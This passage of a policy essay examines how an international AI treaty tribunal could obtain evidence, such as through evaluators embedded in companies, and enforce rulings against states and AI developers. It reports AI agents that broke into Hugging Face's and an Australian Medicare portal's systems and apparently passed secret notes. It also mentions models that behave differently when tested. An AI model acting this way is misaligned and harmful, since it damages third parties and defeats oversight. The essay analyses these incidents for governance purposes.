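Anthropic's first choice of outside evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should evaluate it. METR, another evaluator, accepts no payment from developers, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid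 slowdown calls*, but it uses their models for free. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested in June.

Independent experts may also have no firm opinion. Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, declined to make any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (*Scheming research*). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much about a model's behaviour outside the test settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which METR (2026) calls evaluation awareness.

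The amount of material is another difficulty. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Judges would have to ask which company's model had done such work and how the experts had checked it.

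The shortage should matter less for a hidden training run than for a disputed safety case. The main questions in A's complaint concern chips, cables and electricity, which engineers at universities and public supercomputing centres understand well. For questions about a model's behaviour, a court could draw on the network of testing institutes that Komaitis wants, with accreditation for those that have the skill and security to handle frontier systems. It would help if governments agreed on a list of experts before any dispute and the court itself paid the experts.

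### Witnesses inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that the evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that these embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company did what it claimed. An evaluator with that access might notice a month-long training run that inspectors had missed.

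The companies then negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that until early October both wanted strict control because they feared for their trade secrets. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic's final terms were more generous. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. The design of the models stays off limits, and that may include the number of weights. A court would need that number to estimate training operations by the usual method.

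OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on the project. But Mother Jones points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which employees Apollo meets. Under a further condition quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The blogger considers the agreements well short of what Altman promised in September.

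Any state could submit the evaluators' published report to a tribunal, and the judges could decide how much weight to give it. The evidence behind the report would be much harder to get. Reuters saw a contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and an international tribunal would normally have no power to make an American nonprofit break such a contract. Redactions can also affect a report's conclusions. METR reported that the pace at which Anthropic was improving its models had roughly doubled in a year, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

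National courts could also supply evidence. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, and American courts can order a company to hand over documents. An international tribunal could use any that became public during the case. More directly, a treaty could require each member to pass a law that let evaluators and employees answer the tribunal's questions in closed session, whatever their contracts said, and protected them from dismissal for doing so. Embedded evaluators now work only where a developer has invited them, so A would have no such witness if B's company had never invited one.

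## What could the body order, how fast, and who would carry it out?

If the judges find that state B let a company train a model above the treaty's limit, they must rely on other people to carry out whatever they order, because they cannot shut off the company's chips themselves. The table lists the main remedies from mildest to strongest.

| Remedy | What it would mean for B | Who carries it out |
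|---|---|---|
| Public finding | The judges declare that B broke the limit | Nobody has to, though governments, investors and voters may react |
| Order to disclose or admit inspectors | B hands over the training logs and opens the data centre | B's government, with the company |
| Order to suspend an activity | The company stops training the model or keeps it off the market | B's government, with the company |
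| Loss of treaty benefits | B loses its vote, shared research or access to foreign chips | The treaty organisation and the other members |
| Conditional market access | The company cannot sell its model abroad until it passes safety tests | Regulators in the importing countries |
| Authorised countermeasures | Other members may suspend promises they made to B | Each member that chooses to |

B's government can defeat an order to disclose or suspend by doing nothing. Other states can still withdraw benefits, close their markets or take countermeasures without its consent, but these measures usually do some harm to the states that take them.

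A suspension does limited damage because a company can stop a training run and later resume from the last saved copy of the weights. Developers save these copies regularly in case the hardware fails. If the company rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a day's pause wastes at most $480,000 in rent, and less if the chips can serve customers in the meantime. The company will probably worry more about falling behind rivals that keep training.

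Losing treaty benefits hurts only states that need them. Kenya might value the access to AI infrastructure that Scher and colleagues propose offering members, but the United States and China have their own chips and models.

An injured state may already take countermeasures without a court's permission, within limits that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. It must first call on B to stop, may not use force, and must suspend its countermeasures once the breach has ended and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides. Prior authorisation would protect the injured state from acting on a mistake. The judges could also cap the response, as WTO arbitrators do with trade retaliation.

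Compensation does little to stop a training run, but it would suit the earlier case of the disabled hospital network. The responsible state would pay and could then try to recover the money from the company.

### Closing markets to untested models

The policy researchers Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr have proposed a form of pressure that doesn't need the consent of the United States or China. According to the summary of their article in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union would make access to their combined markets depend on agreed safety requirements, including mandatory testing before release and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities, pool money for safety research and monitor incidents together. LaForge and Orr want them to agree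 on a common position, with clear red lines, for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

This would be regulation, and it could start without a tribunal. But Japan and India might disagree, on the same evidence, about whether a model had passed its audit. A joint panel could settle the question for all the members, and their regulators would then admit the model or keep it out. The requirements would apply to each company, so a careful developer would not lose its markets because another developer in its country was reckless, as it could under the country-wide certificates that Trager and colleagues propose.

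The pressure has limits. Suppose a developer earns $100 billion a year, $30 billion of it in these markets. It would accept a test that cost it $1 billion in delays, but it would not abandon a model that it expected to bring in an extra $50 billion a year elsewhere. A developer that used its best model only for its own research would have no sales to lose. Hospitals and businesses in Brazil would also lose access to a banned model, and they would press their government for an exception if the model was much better than the alternatives.

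### Force under MIRI's draft

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues goes much further than countermeasures. If a member has "credible evidence" that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to, the member may take Protective Actions, even against a target in a country that never joined. These include sabotaging the project by hacking, seizing chip clusters and destroying hardware by military force.

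An action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the state must first try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and it may not annex territory or use the action as a pretext for regime change. As soon as security permits, it must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

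The text does not require a ruling before a state uses force. The notes express only a hope that governments will wait for one, and acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from acting when it thinks its security is at stake. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can punish one that was unnecessary or disproportionate, but it could not condemn an American strike without an American vote. The related draft in If Anyone Builds It doesn't require a prior ruling either. It commits members to the dispute procedure in order to "minimize unnecessary Protective Actions", and has its council report each review to a conference of all members.

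This omission is dangerous because both drafts presume that anyone who trains beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In the earlier dispute about three linked training runs, if state A was sure of its reading, it could treat B's third run as grounds for sabotage while the Council was still deciding what the text meant. The proportionality requirement should rule out an attack over a disagreement about wording, but A would judge whether its attack was proportionate before anyone else did.

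The permission to use force might also be invalid. The UN Charter bans force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and it prevails over other treaties. Scher and colleagues rely on the right to self-defence in Article 51, but that article refers to an armed attack, and most international lawyers reject force against a threat that is not yet imminent.

A better text would give the judges a deadline, perhaps 72 hours, and forbid force until they ruled or the deadline passed. Even then, a ruling might not restrain anyone. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the morning after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Scher and colleagues cite those strikes as a precedent for Article XII.

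### Orders before the final ruling

The judges would need provisional measures to stop a 29-day training run. These are binding orders made before the final ruling to prevent irreparable harm. The judges might order B to suspend the run, preserve the logs and stop the company from releasing the weights.

Lawyers disagreed for more than 50 years about whether such orders from the International Court of Justice were binding. The court settled the question in a case about two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, arrested in Arizona in 1982 after a murder during an attempted bank robbery. American officials did not tell them of their right to contact the German consulate, which learned of the case only in 1992. Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999. Germany sued on 2 March, the day before Walter's execution was due. On 3 March, the court ordered the United States to take all measures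 at its disposal to keep him alive until it had ruled, but Arizona executed him that day.

The statute of the International Court of Justice was ambiguous about whether provisional measures are binding. The English text lets the court "indicate" measures that "ought" to be taken, while the equally authoritative French text sounds more like a command. In *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America) (Merits)* (2001), the court relied on the statute's purpose to settle the question. It reasoned that a court that exists to settle disputes by binding decisions must be able to protect the rights in dispute until it decides, so its provisional measures must also be binding. It held, by 13 votes to 2, that the United States had broken the court's order for provisional measures.

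In LaGrand, the United States argued that it had almost no time to act and that power in a federal country is divided. The judges answered that American authorities had not taken all the steps they could have. They added that they would have considered the time pressure if Germany had asked for compensation rather than only a finding. A government that received an order about a training run could make similar excuses, since it might have only hours to act and a private company would operate the chips.

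Making the orders binding did not guarantee that states would obey them. *Thou Shalt not Violate Provisional Measures* (2001) notes that states had often disregarded them, and gives four examples from 1951 to 1993, including the case of the American hostages in Tehran. In March 2022, the court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine less than three weeks after Ukraine requested the order, but Russia continued the war.

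Russia was also the respondent in a case closer to an AI dispute, because the property was private. In September 2013, Russian officers seized the Arctic Sunrise, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship, during a protest at an Arctic oil platform and detained the 30 people on board. The Netherlands asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for provisional measures on 21 October. The tribunal held a hearing on 6 November and issued its order on 22 November, 32 days after the request. A 29-day training run started on the day of the request would have finished three days before the order.

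The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Russia, by 19 votes to 2, to release the ship Arctic Sunrise and the detained people immediately once the Netherlands had provided a €3.6 million bond (*Tribunal Orders the Release of the Arctic Sunrise and the Detained Persons*, 2013). Russia refused to take part, so the tribunal relied on the best available evidence to avoid putting the Netherlands at a disadvantage. It also did not have to settle every argument about jurisdiction, only to find that the separate arbitrators who would hear the main dispute appeared to have the power to do so. A court for AI could apply both rules to a state that refused to take part.

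Russia did not obey on time. Its courts had already begun to release the detainees on bail, but the foreigners could not leave until parliament passed an amnesty in December. The ship stayed in Murmansk until the following summer. The arbitrators later held that Russia had violated the order. In 2019 Russia paid €2.7 million to settle the case.

The bond is worth copying. If state A wanted a company in state B to stop a training run, the judges could make A deposit enough to cover the cost of the pause in case its accusation proved wrong. At $480,000 a day, a 32-day pause would require about $15 million. A government with a serious suspicion could easily afford this, but it might hesitate to risk the money to harass a competitor.

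### The attack on Hugging Face

In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, much of the delay came before anybody could have filed a case. OpenAI executives traced the attack's origins to 7 May, when the company was testing an unreleased model, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). Accounts differ about when the attack began. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first recorded action to 9 July and the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems, the ones its customers use, to 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access two days later.

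Both companies are American, but suppose Hugging Face had been French and an AI treaty had let France bring a complaint against the United States.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the judges could have ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | The events leading to the attack began inside OpenAI | Nothing, because France knew of no danger |
| 9 to 13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing against the United States, because France did not know who was responsible |
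| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | At most, that all members make their developers save logs and check their own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible | Suspension of similar tests, if OpenAI had told the judges or France |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted responsibility in public | Suspension, preservation of evidence and access for inspectors |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers published reports | A wider investigation and, after a hearing, compensation |

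The order in the 16 July row would need special wording in the treaty, because a court can normally give orders only to the parties in a case. The order might have helped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July OpenAI's agents identified a weakness in a machine underlying their testing environment. OpenAI was then investigating a breach of its own systems but had not connected it with Hugging Face. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, it made the connection a day later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that the company had already done so.

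If France had complained on 21 July, a court as quick as the one in LaGrand could have issued an order on 22 July. At the speed of the Arctic Sunrise case, the order would have come on 22 August. Either would have been too late to prevent the attack. Even an order issued one day after the first intrusion would have been too late, because Willison's timeline shows the agents gaining administrator control of several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours.

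For an attack this fast, duties that apply automatically would do more than any judge. The treaty could require developers to report serious warning signs within a day or two and to save their logs whenever an agent escaped. Judges would then be useful mainly for bringing out the full story. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own executives had traced the attack to 7 May, two months before the period covered by the resulting 91-page analysis. A court could have ordered the United States to obtain the records from that date onwards.

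### When does it pay to comply?

A government that receives an unwelcome order will compare what it gains by disobeying with what it stands to lose. Game theorists use a simple model for this, in which the same states deal with one another year after year. Let *b* be the yearly benefit that B gets from cooperation, and *d* the weight it places on next year, so that a benefit of 1 next year is worth *d* today. If B breaks the agreement, it makes a one-time gain, and from next year the others stop cooperating with it for good. B then loses *db* for next year, *d*²*b* for the year after, and so on:

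*db* + *d*²*b* + *d*³*b* + … = *db*/(1 − *d*)

B complies if its one-time gain is no larger than this sum. With *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, the sum is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so B would forgo any gain worth up to nine years of cooperation.

AI could greatly lower the limit, because a forbidden model might give B such an advantage in weapons or hacking that the others could no longer punish it. If there is a 50% chance of this, B's expected loss halves and the limit falls to 4.5.

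| Situation | Largest gain that B would forgo |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 9 |
| The others begin to respond a year later | 8.1 |
| A 50% chance that the breach ends the others' power to respond | 4.5 |
| The others detect only 20% of breaches | 1.8 |
| B's leaders care little about the future (*d* = 0.5) | 1 |

A year's delay in court is therefore not serious unless B uses the year to gain an advantage that nobody can counter. Better detection raises the limit more than faster rulings do, but the other members must still agree that what they have detected is a breach. Without a ruling, some might believe B's denial and keep cooperating with it. If B kept half the benefits of cooperation for this reason, the limit would again be 4.5.

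The model treats B as one person with settled preferences, although its ministers and companies may want different things. It assumes that the others will end cooperation permanently, although this would hurt them too and they might soon relent. It also leaves out the chance that judges wrongly punish a state that complied. Finke adds that a good reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trade with those that lack it, but he is unsure that they will. If they need that trade less, *b* shrinks.

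The gain from a breach is the hardest number to estimate. A leader who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world may see the gain as almost unlimited, and no realistic value of *b* would be enough to deter them. A leader who agrees with Scher and colleagues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone sees no gain and needs no punishment to comply. Persuading governments of the danger could therefore improve compliance more than any remedy in the treaty.

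### Leaving the treaty

A government can also escape future rulings by withdrawing. Under Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member may leave after 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Because the member decides this itself, a court would have little to review. The withdrawing state would still face Protective Actions if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that it is hard to create effective barriers to leaving, and cite North Korea, which continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions after it left the non-proliferation treaty. They suggest that governments could place important data centres in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

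Finke's shorter notice period of four months is meant for a different danger, that a country outside the treaty buys enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members would want to be free to train larger models before the data centre is ready. The fastest current plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre allows 12 months, but Finke bases his period on the four-month building record mentioned earlier. His notice period is also fairly ordinary, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study he cites.

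Finke's argument assumes that the members can't prevent or foresee the outsider's purchase. If they could track chip sales well, they would have more warning and could accept a longer notice period. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. General treaty law would then normally bar a member from withdrawing on its own, unless the parties had intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied such a right.

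Short notice of withdrawal also leaves other states less time to sue. In November 2012 Colombia gave a year's notice that it was leaving a treaty under which other Latin American states could take it to the International Court of Justice. Nicaragua filed a case one day before the year ended, and the court ruled that it had jurisdiction. With four months' notice, a state that suspected a secret training run would have only those four months to find enough evidence to file.

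A treaty could keep 12 months as the normal period and let the judges shorten it to four if the withdrawing state proved that an outsider had acquired the necessary chips. Sales records and satellite images could help the judges settle that question of fact. They would have to decide it within weeks, or the outsider's data centre might be running before they finished.

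## How can rulings bind the companies that own the chips?

An AI treaty would bind the governments that joined it, but companies decide what to train, how to test it and whether to tell anyone about an accident. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so one order may have to cover both the developer and the chips' owner, neither of which would be a member of the treaty. A break-in at an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to hold a state responsible for what a company's AI does.

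### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance programme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, publishes statistics on medical spending through an online portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the break-in to early on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States).

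OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get unpublished data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed. It then found that the Medicare server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

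OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia expressed "extreme concern" about the incident to OpenAI's chief executive, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters he was deeply disappointed by the delay. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

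### Was it an act of the United States?

To hold the United States responsible, Australia would have to prove that the break-in was attributable to the United States, meaning that it legally counts as an act of that state, and that it breached an obligation the United States owed. These requirements come from Article 2 of the articles on state responsibility, drafted by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts.

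A state is responsible for its own organs, such as ministries and armed forces, and for bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. It is not normally responsible for private companies. According to the commission's commentary, reproduced by IHRDA, an African human rights institute, the conduct of every citizen and company could in theory be attributed to their state under international law, but it is not, partly in recognition that people act on their own account. OpenAI is a private company, and signing the voluntary White House accord three months after the break-in did not make it a public authority.

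Article 8 makes an exception for people who act on a state's instructions, direction or control. The leading case on control is Nicaragua's suit against the United States, which had armed and financed the contras, a rebel force fighting the Nicaraguan government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice required proof that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the contras broke the laws of war, and found that American support, however large, did not prove it. As the International Law Commission puts it, general dependence and support are not enough. In the Tadić case, the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of overall control for organised armed groups, but even that required a state to help plan and supervise military operations. The International Court of Justice kept its effective control test in 2007.

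Australia would fail both tests. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* observes that nobody has suggested Washington ordered the intrusion, and that OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either. The result would probably be different if a US government laboratory had run the same agent. Under Article 7, a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions, so the United States could not avoid responsibility by saying that the laboratory had only asked for research on medical spending. The United States could also become responsible under Article 11 if it adopted the break-in as its own. The court held in 1980 that Iran had done this by endorsing the students who occupied the American embassy in Tehran.

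Australia would still have to identify a rule of international law that the break-in violated. Governments disagree about whether it is unlawful to enter another state's computers without damaging them, and Britain has denied that a general rule of sovereignty forbids it. Australia would not have to show that anyone had committed a crime. The agent broke no current Australian law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but under Article 3, whether a state has acted wrongfully depends only on international law.

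### Did the United States take enough care?

Australia's better argument would be that the United States failed to control OpenAI. This argument relies on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop private actors under its jurisdiction from harming other states. The best-known source of this duty is a dispute over a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington state. Canada agreed to arbitration in 1935 and accepted that it would pay for proven damage, so the United States did not need to show that the Canadian government controlled the smelter.

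The arbitrators awarded $78,000 in 1938, on top of $350,000 that Canada had already agreed to pay for earlier damage. In their final decision, in 1941, they held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, to cause injury by fumes in another state. They also set limits on the smelter's emissions that varied with the season and the weather, and required instruments to check them. Canada had to make the company comply. The arbitrators regulated a private plant in detail without running it, which is close to what an AI tribunal would do.

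The rule in the Trail Smelter arbitration covered only injury "of serious consequence", established by clear and convincing evidence. OpenAI's admission would help Australia meet the standard of evidence, but Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called the direct effects minor. The United States could also argue that it had no reason to expect the Medicare break-in, because the attack on Hugging Face came a month later and OpenAI did not notice the break-in until August. That defence would be much weaker if another American AI agent broke into a foreign government's computers in 2027, because any government would by then know of the danger and judges could ask what the United States had done about it.

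Judges could also reduce any compensation because Australia was careless. Its own systems missed the intrusion, and it left the warning unread for a day and a half. Most importantly, Australia could not take the case to the International Court of Justice without American consent or a treaty with a dispute clause. A new treaty could provide that clause and also define reasonable care, which is the purpose of the most familiar way to reach private companies.

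### Through their governments

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, and to make it a crime. Members must also extend their criminal law to their own citizens abroad, name a national authority to deal with the OPCW, and report the laws they pass. An AI treaty could use almost the same words, but its drafters would need to add companies to the duty to cover conduct abroad, which applies only to individuals. If an American developer's foreign subsidiary trained a forbidden model in the Gulf, a copy of Article VII would oblige the United States to apply its criminal law to the American engineers working there but not to the subsidiary, which would be left to the host country.

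Passing a law is only part of the duty, and the fullest account of the rest comes from deep-sea mining. A company that wants to mine the international seabed needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which was set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and sponsorship from one of the Authority's member states. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, wanted to sponsor a company but feared it could not afford to pay for an accident. At Nauru's prompting, the Authority asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, what obligations a sponsoring state has.

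In its advisory opinion of 1 February 2011, the chamber said that a sponsor must do its utmost to make the contractor behave well, but does not guarantee that it will. The sponsor must pass laws, enforce them and supervise the contractor. A contract between the two is not enough. The care required rises with the risk, and may increase as scientists learn more. The sponsor also has duties of its own, such as taking precautions when the science is uncertain and making sure that the contractor assesses the environmental effects. Nauru would have to meet the same general standard as a rich country, since companies could otherwise choose the sponsor with the weakest rules.

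An AI treaty could apply this to the Medicare case by listing what a careful government requires, such as testing agents on isolated computers and notifying foreign victims within 72 hours. The judges would then ask whether the United States had passed such rules and checked that OpenAI followed them. If it had done neither, Australia could win without showing that American officials knew about the agent. If the United States had a good law and inspected the company regularly, it would probably win even though the break-in happened.

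That fairness can leave victims without full compensation. Under the 2011 opinion, the contractor pays for damage it wrongfully causes, and the sponsor pays only if its own failure helped to cause the damage. If the sponsor took all the necessary steps and the contractor goes bankrupt, nobody pays for the damage the contractor can't cover. The chamber suggested that the Authority might set up a trust fund for such cases. A stricter treaty could make states liable for damage caused by private developers, even if the states had been careful. The Outer Space Treaty already does something like this, because Article VI makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space as well as its own.

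If a company refuses to obey a ruling, its government must enforce it through the police and the courts, and those courts follow national law. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had to reconsider the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans because it had violated the same consular right as in the LaGrand case. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the US Supreme Court held that neither the international judgment nor the president's instruction bound Texas without a law from Congress. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August. An American president trying to enforce a ruling against OpenAI could face the same obstacle. Members of an AI treaty should therefore pass laws in advance that require companies to obey the tribunal's rulings, or at least let a national regulator enforce them.

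Even a good law can let a government avoid a treaty obligation. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives members no such right.

Without waiting for the United States to act, Australia's government announced plans in November for a regulator that could penalise AI companies, including those that refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. It is also considering a crime of failure to prevent, which would punish a company that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm. This is much like due diligence, but it applies directly to the company. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that some experts had wanted OpenAI prosecuted for the June break-in. A prosecution would have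 been difficult, because software cannot be a defendant and prosecutors would have had to prove that a person or company was at fault. The police never opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches, and acknowledged that reporting is currently voluntary. Australia plans to introduce its law in 2027. The law should be effective against companies that want Australian customers, but without American help it would be hard to collect a fine larger than a company's assets in Australia.

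### Directly, by treaty

The Seabed Disputes Chamber can also hear cases in which a private company is a party. Under Article 187 of the law of the sea convention, a contractor and the Authority can sue each other over their contract, or over conduct that harms the other's legitimate interests. A company whose application the Authority has rejected can also sue. The contractor's government receives notice and may take part, but the company doesn't need the government's permission to sue. Either side can instead send a dispute about the meaning of the contract to commercial arbitrators, who must refer any question about the convention to the chamber.

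The chamber consists of 11 of the tribunal's 21 judges. They may decide whether the Authority has broken the contract or the convention, but Article 189 forbids them to substitute their own discretion for the Authority's. They could not, for example, rewrite its environmental rules because they preferred stricter ones. An AI treaty could likewise have one body set limits and another judge breaches.

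A company that loses has two reasons to obey. Each member state must enforce the chamber's decisions as it would those of its own highest court, so the winner can pursue the company's property in any of those countries. The Authority can also suspend or end the contract of a company that ignores a final ruling. The company must pay for damage it wrongfully causes, and the order applies to it directly, without its government having to pass it on.

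The Seabed Disputes Chamber's power to bind companies has never been tested against one that refused to comply. By 2025, almost three decades after its first judges took office, the Chamber had issued the 2011 opinion but had decided no contested cases. Perhaps contractors and the Authority had little to dispute because commercial mining had not begun and contractors were still exploring. The Chamber is evidence that governments are willing to put a private company before an international court, but not that a powerful company would obey the court's ruling.

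The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because AI developers don't depend on an international body as seabed miners do. No country owns the deep seabed, so a mining company needs a contract from the Authority to have a secure claim to a site. A developer with a data centre in Texas needs only American permission. An AI treaty could create a similar dependence by requiring members to forbid any run above a threshold unless the developer has signed an agreement with the treaty organisation that includes accepting the court's jurisdiction. The cloud company could sign too, so that one ruling would bind both the developer and the owner of the chips.

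Under the seabed rules, a state that is not a party to a contract cannot use it to sue the company. If the AI treaty copied those rules, the treaty organisation could sue OpenAI, but Australia could only sue the United States. To let Australia sue OpenAI directly, the treaty could also give a right of action to any state whose computers an agent had entered.

### By contract

Companies can also accept binding arbitration without a treaty, as clothing brands did in Bangladesh. On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building there collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them workers in its clothing factories. Western brands bought from such factories but did not own them, and the brands' own safety audits had done little good. Within weeks, brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and more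 than 200 eventually joined. They agreed to pay for independent inspections, make suppliers carry out repairs and stop buying from those that refused.

Disputes first went to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives, chaired by the International Labour Organization. Either side could then take the dispute to binding arbitration. In 2016 the unions brought two cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague against two brands, whose names remain secret. They claimed that the brands had neither made their suppliers finish repairs on time nor helped make the repairs affordable. In September 2017 the arbitrators rejected the brands' argument that the unions had not met the conditions for bringing a case.

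Both brands then settled, so the arbitrators never ruled on whether either had broken the Accord. The terms of the first settlement, in December 2017, are confidential. Under the second, announced in January 2018, the brand paid $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers. The cases suggest that a credible threat of a binding award can push a company to settle. They took less than two years, which is faster than most disputes between states.

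If a brand had refused to pay an award, the unions could have asked a national court to enforce it under the New York Convention of 1958. More than 170 countries, including the United States and China, have agreed to enforce foreign arbitral awards with few exceptions. An arbitrator's award against a company can therefore be easier to enforce than an international court's judgment against the company's government, because the winner can collect from the company's bank accounts in any country where a court will enforce the award.

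An AI version would need another party to the contract with a reason to sue. Unions filled that role in Bangladesh. For AI, governments that buy the models could fill it, or a safety institute acting for the public. Australia, for example, could refuse to buy from any developer that had not agreed to arbitrate over harm to Australian computers. Cloud companies could also sign and promise to suspend a developer's service if arbitrators ordered it, much as the brands promised to drop unsafe factories.

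An award of money would be easier to enforce than an order to stop training. The United States and China apply the New York Convention only to disputes that their law considers commercial, and a court may refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with public policy. A contract could state that the dispute is commercial, but a judge in California might still hesitate to halt a major laboratory's work on the orders of three private arbitrators. The contract could instead require the developer to pay a large sum for each day it delays complying, and to deposit the money in advance.

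The bigger limitation is that no company has to sign. Walmart and Gap stayed out of the Bangladesh Accord and helped create a rival scheme that gave unions no comparable power to take companies to arbitration. More than a thousand deaths and a great deal of bad publicity had persuaded other companies to join the Accord. A developer that expected an outside panel to stop its most valuable project would have good reason to refuse, unless governments or large customers made signing a condition of doing business.

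If each route had existed in June 2026, the Medicare case might have gone as follows.

| Route | Who could sue | Who would pay | If OpenAI refused to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the government | Australia, against the United States | The United States if it had been careless; OpenAI under national law | American regulators and courts could force it; if they did nothing, the United States would be in breach |
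| Directly by treaty | The treaty organisation, and Australia if the treaty allowed it | OpenAI | Courts in any member state could seize its property, and it could lose permission for large training runs |
| By contract | Australia, if it had signed a contract with OpenAI | OpenAI | A court where it had assets could enforce the award, and its cloud company could suspend service |

These routes can be combined to support one another. A treaty could require governments to make their companies sign the arbitration agreement, so that it would no longer cover only companies that volunteer. The New York Convention would then make many awards enforceable even where a government was slow to act. This would still require the countries with the largest developers to join the treaty.

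### Courts inside the companies

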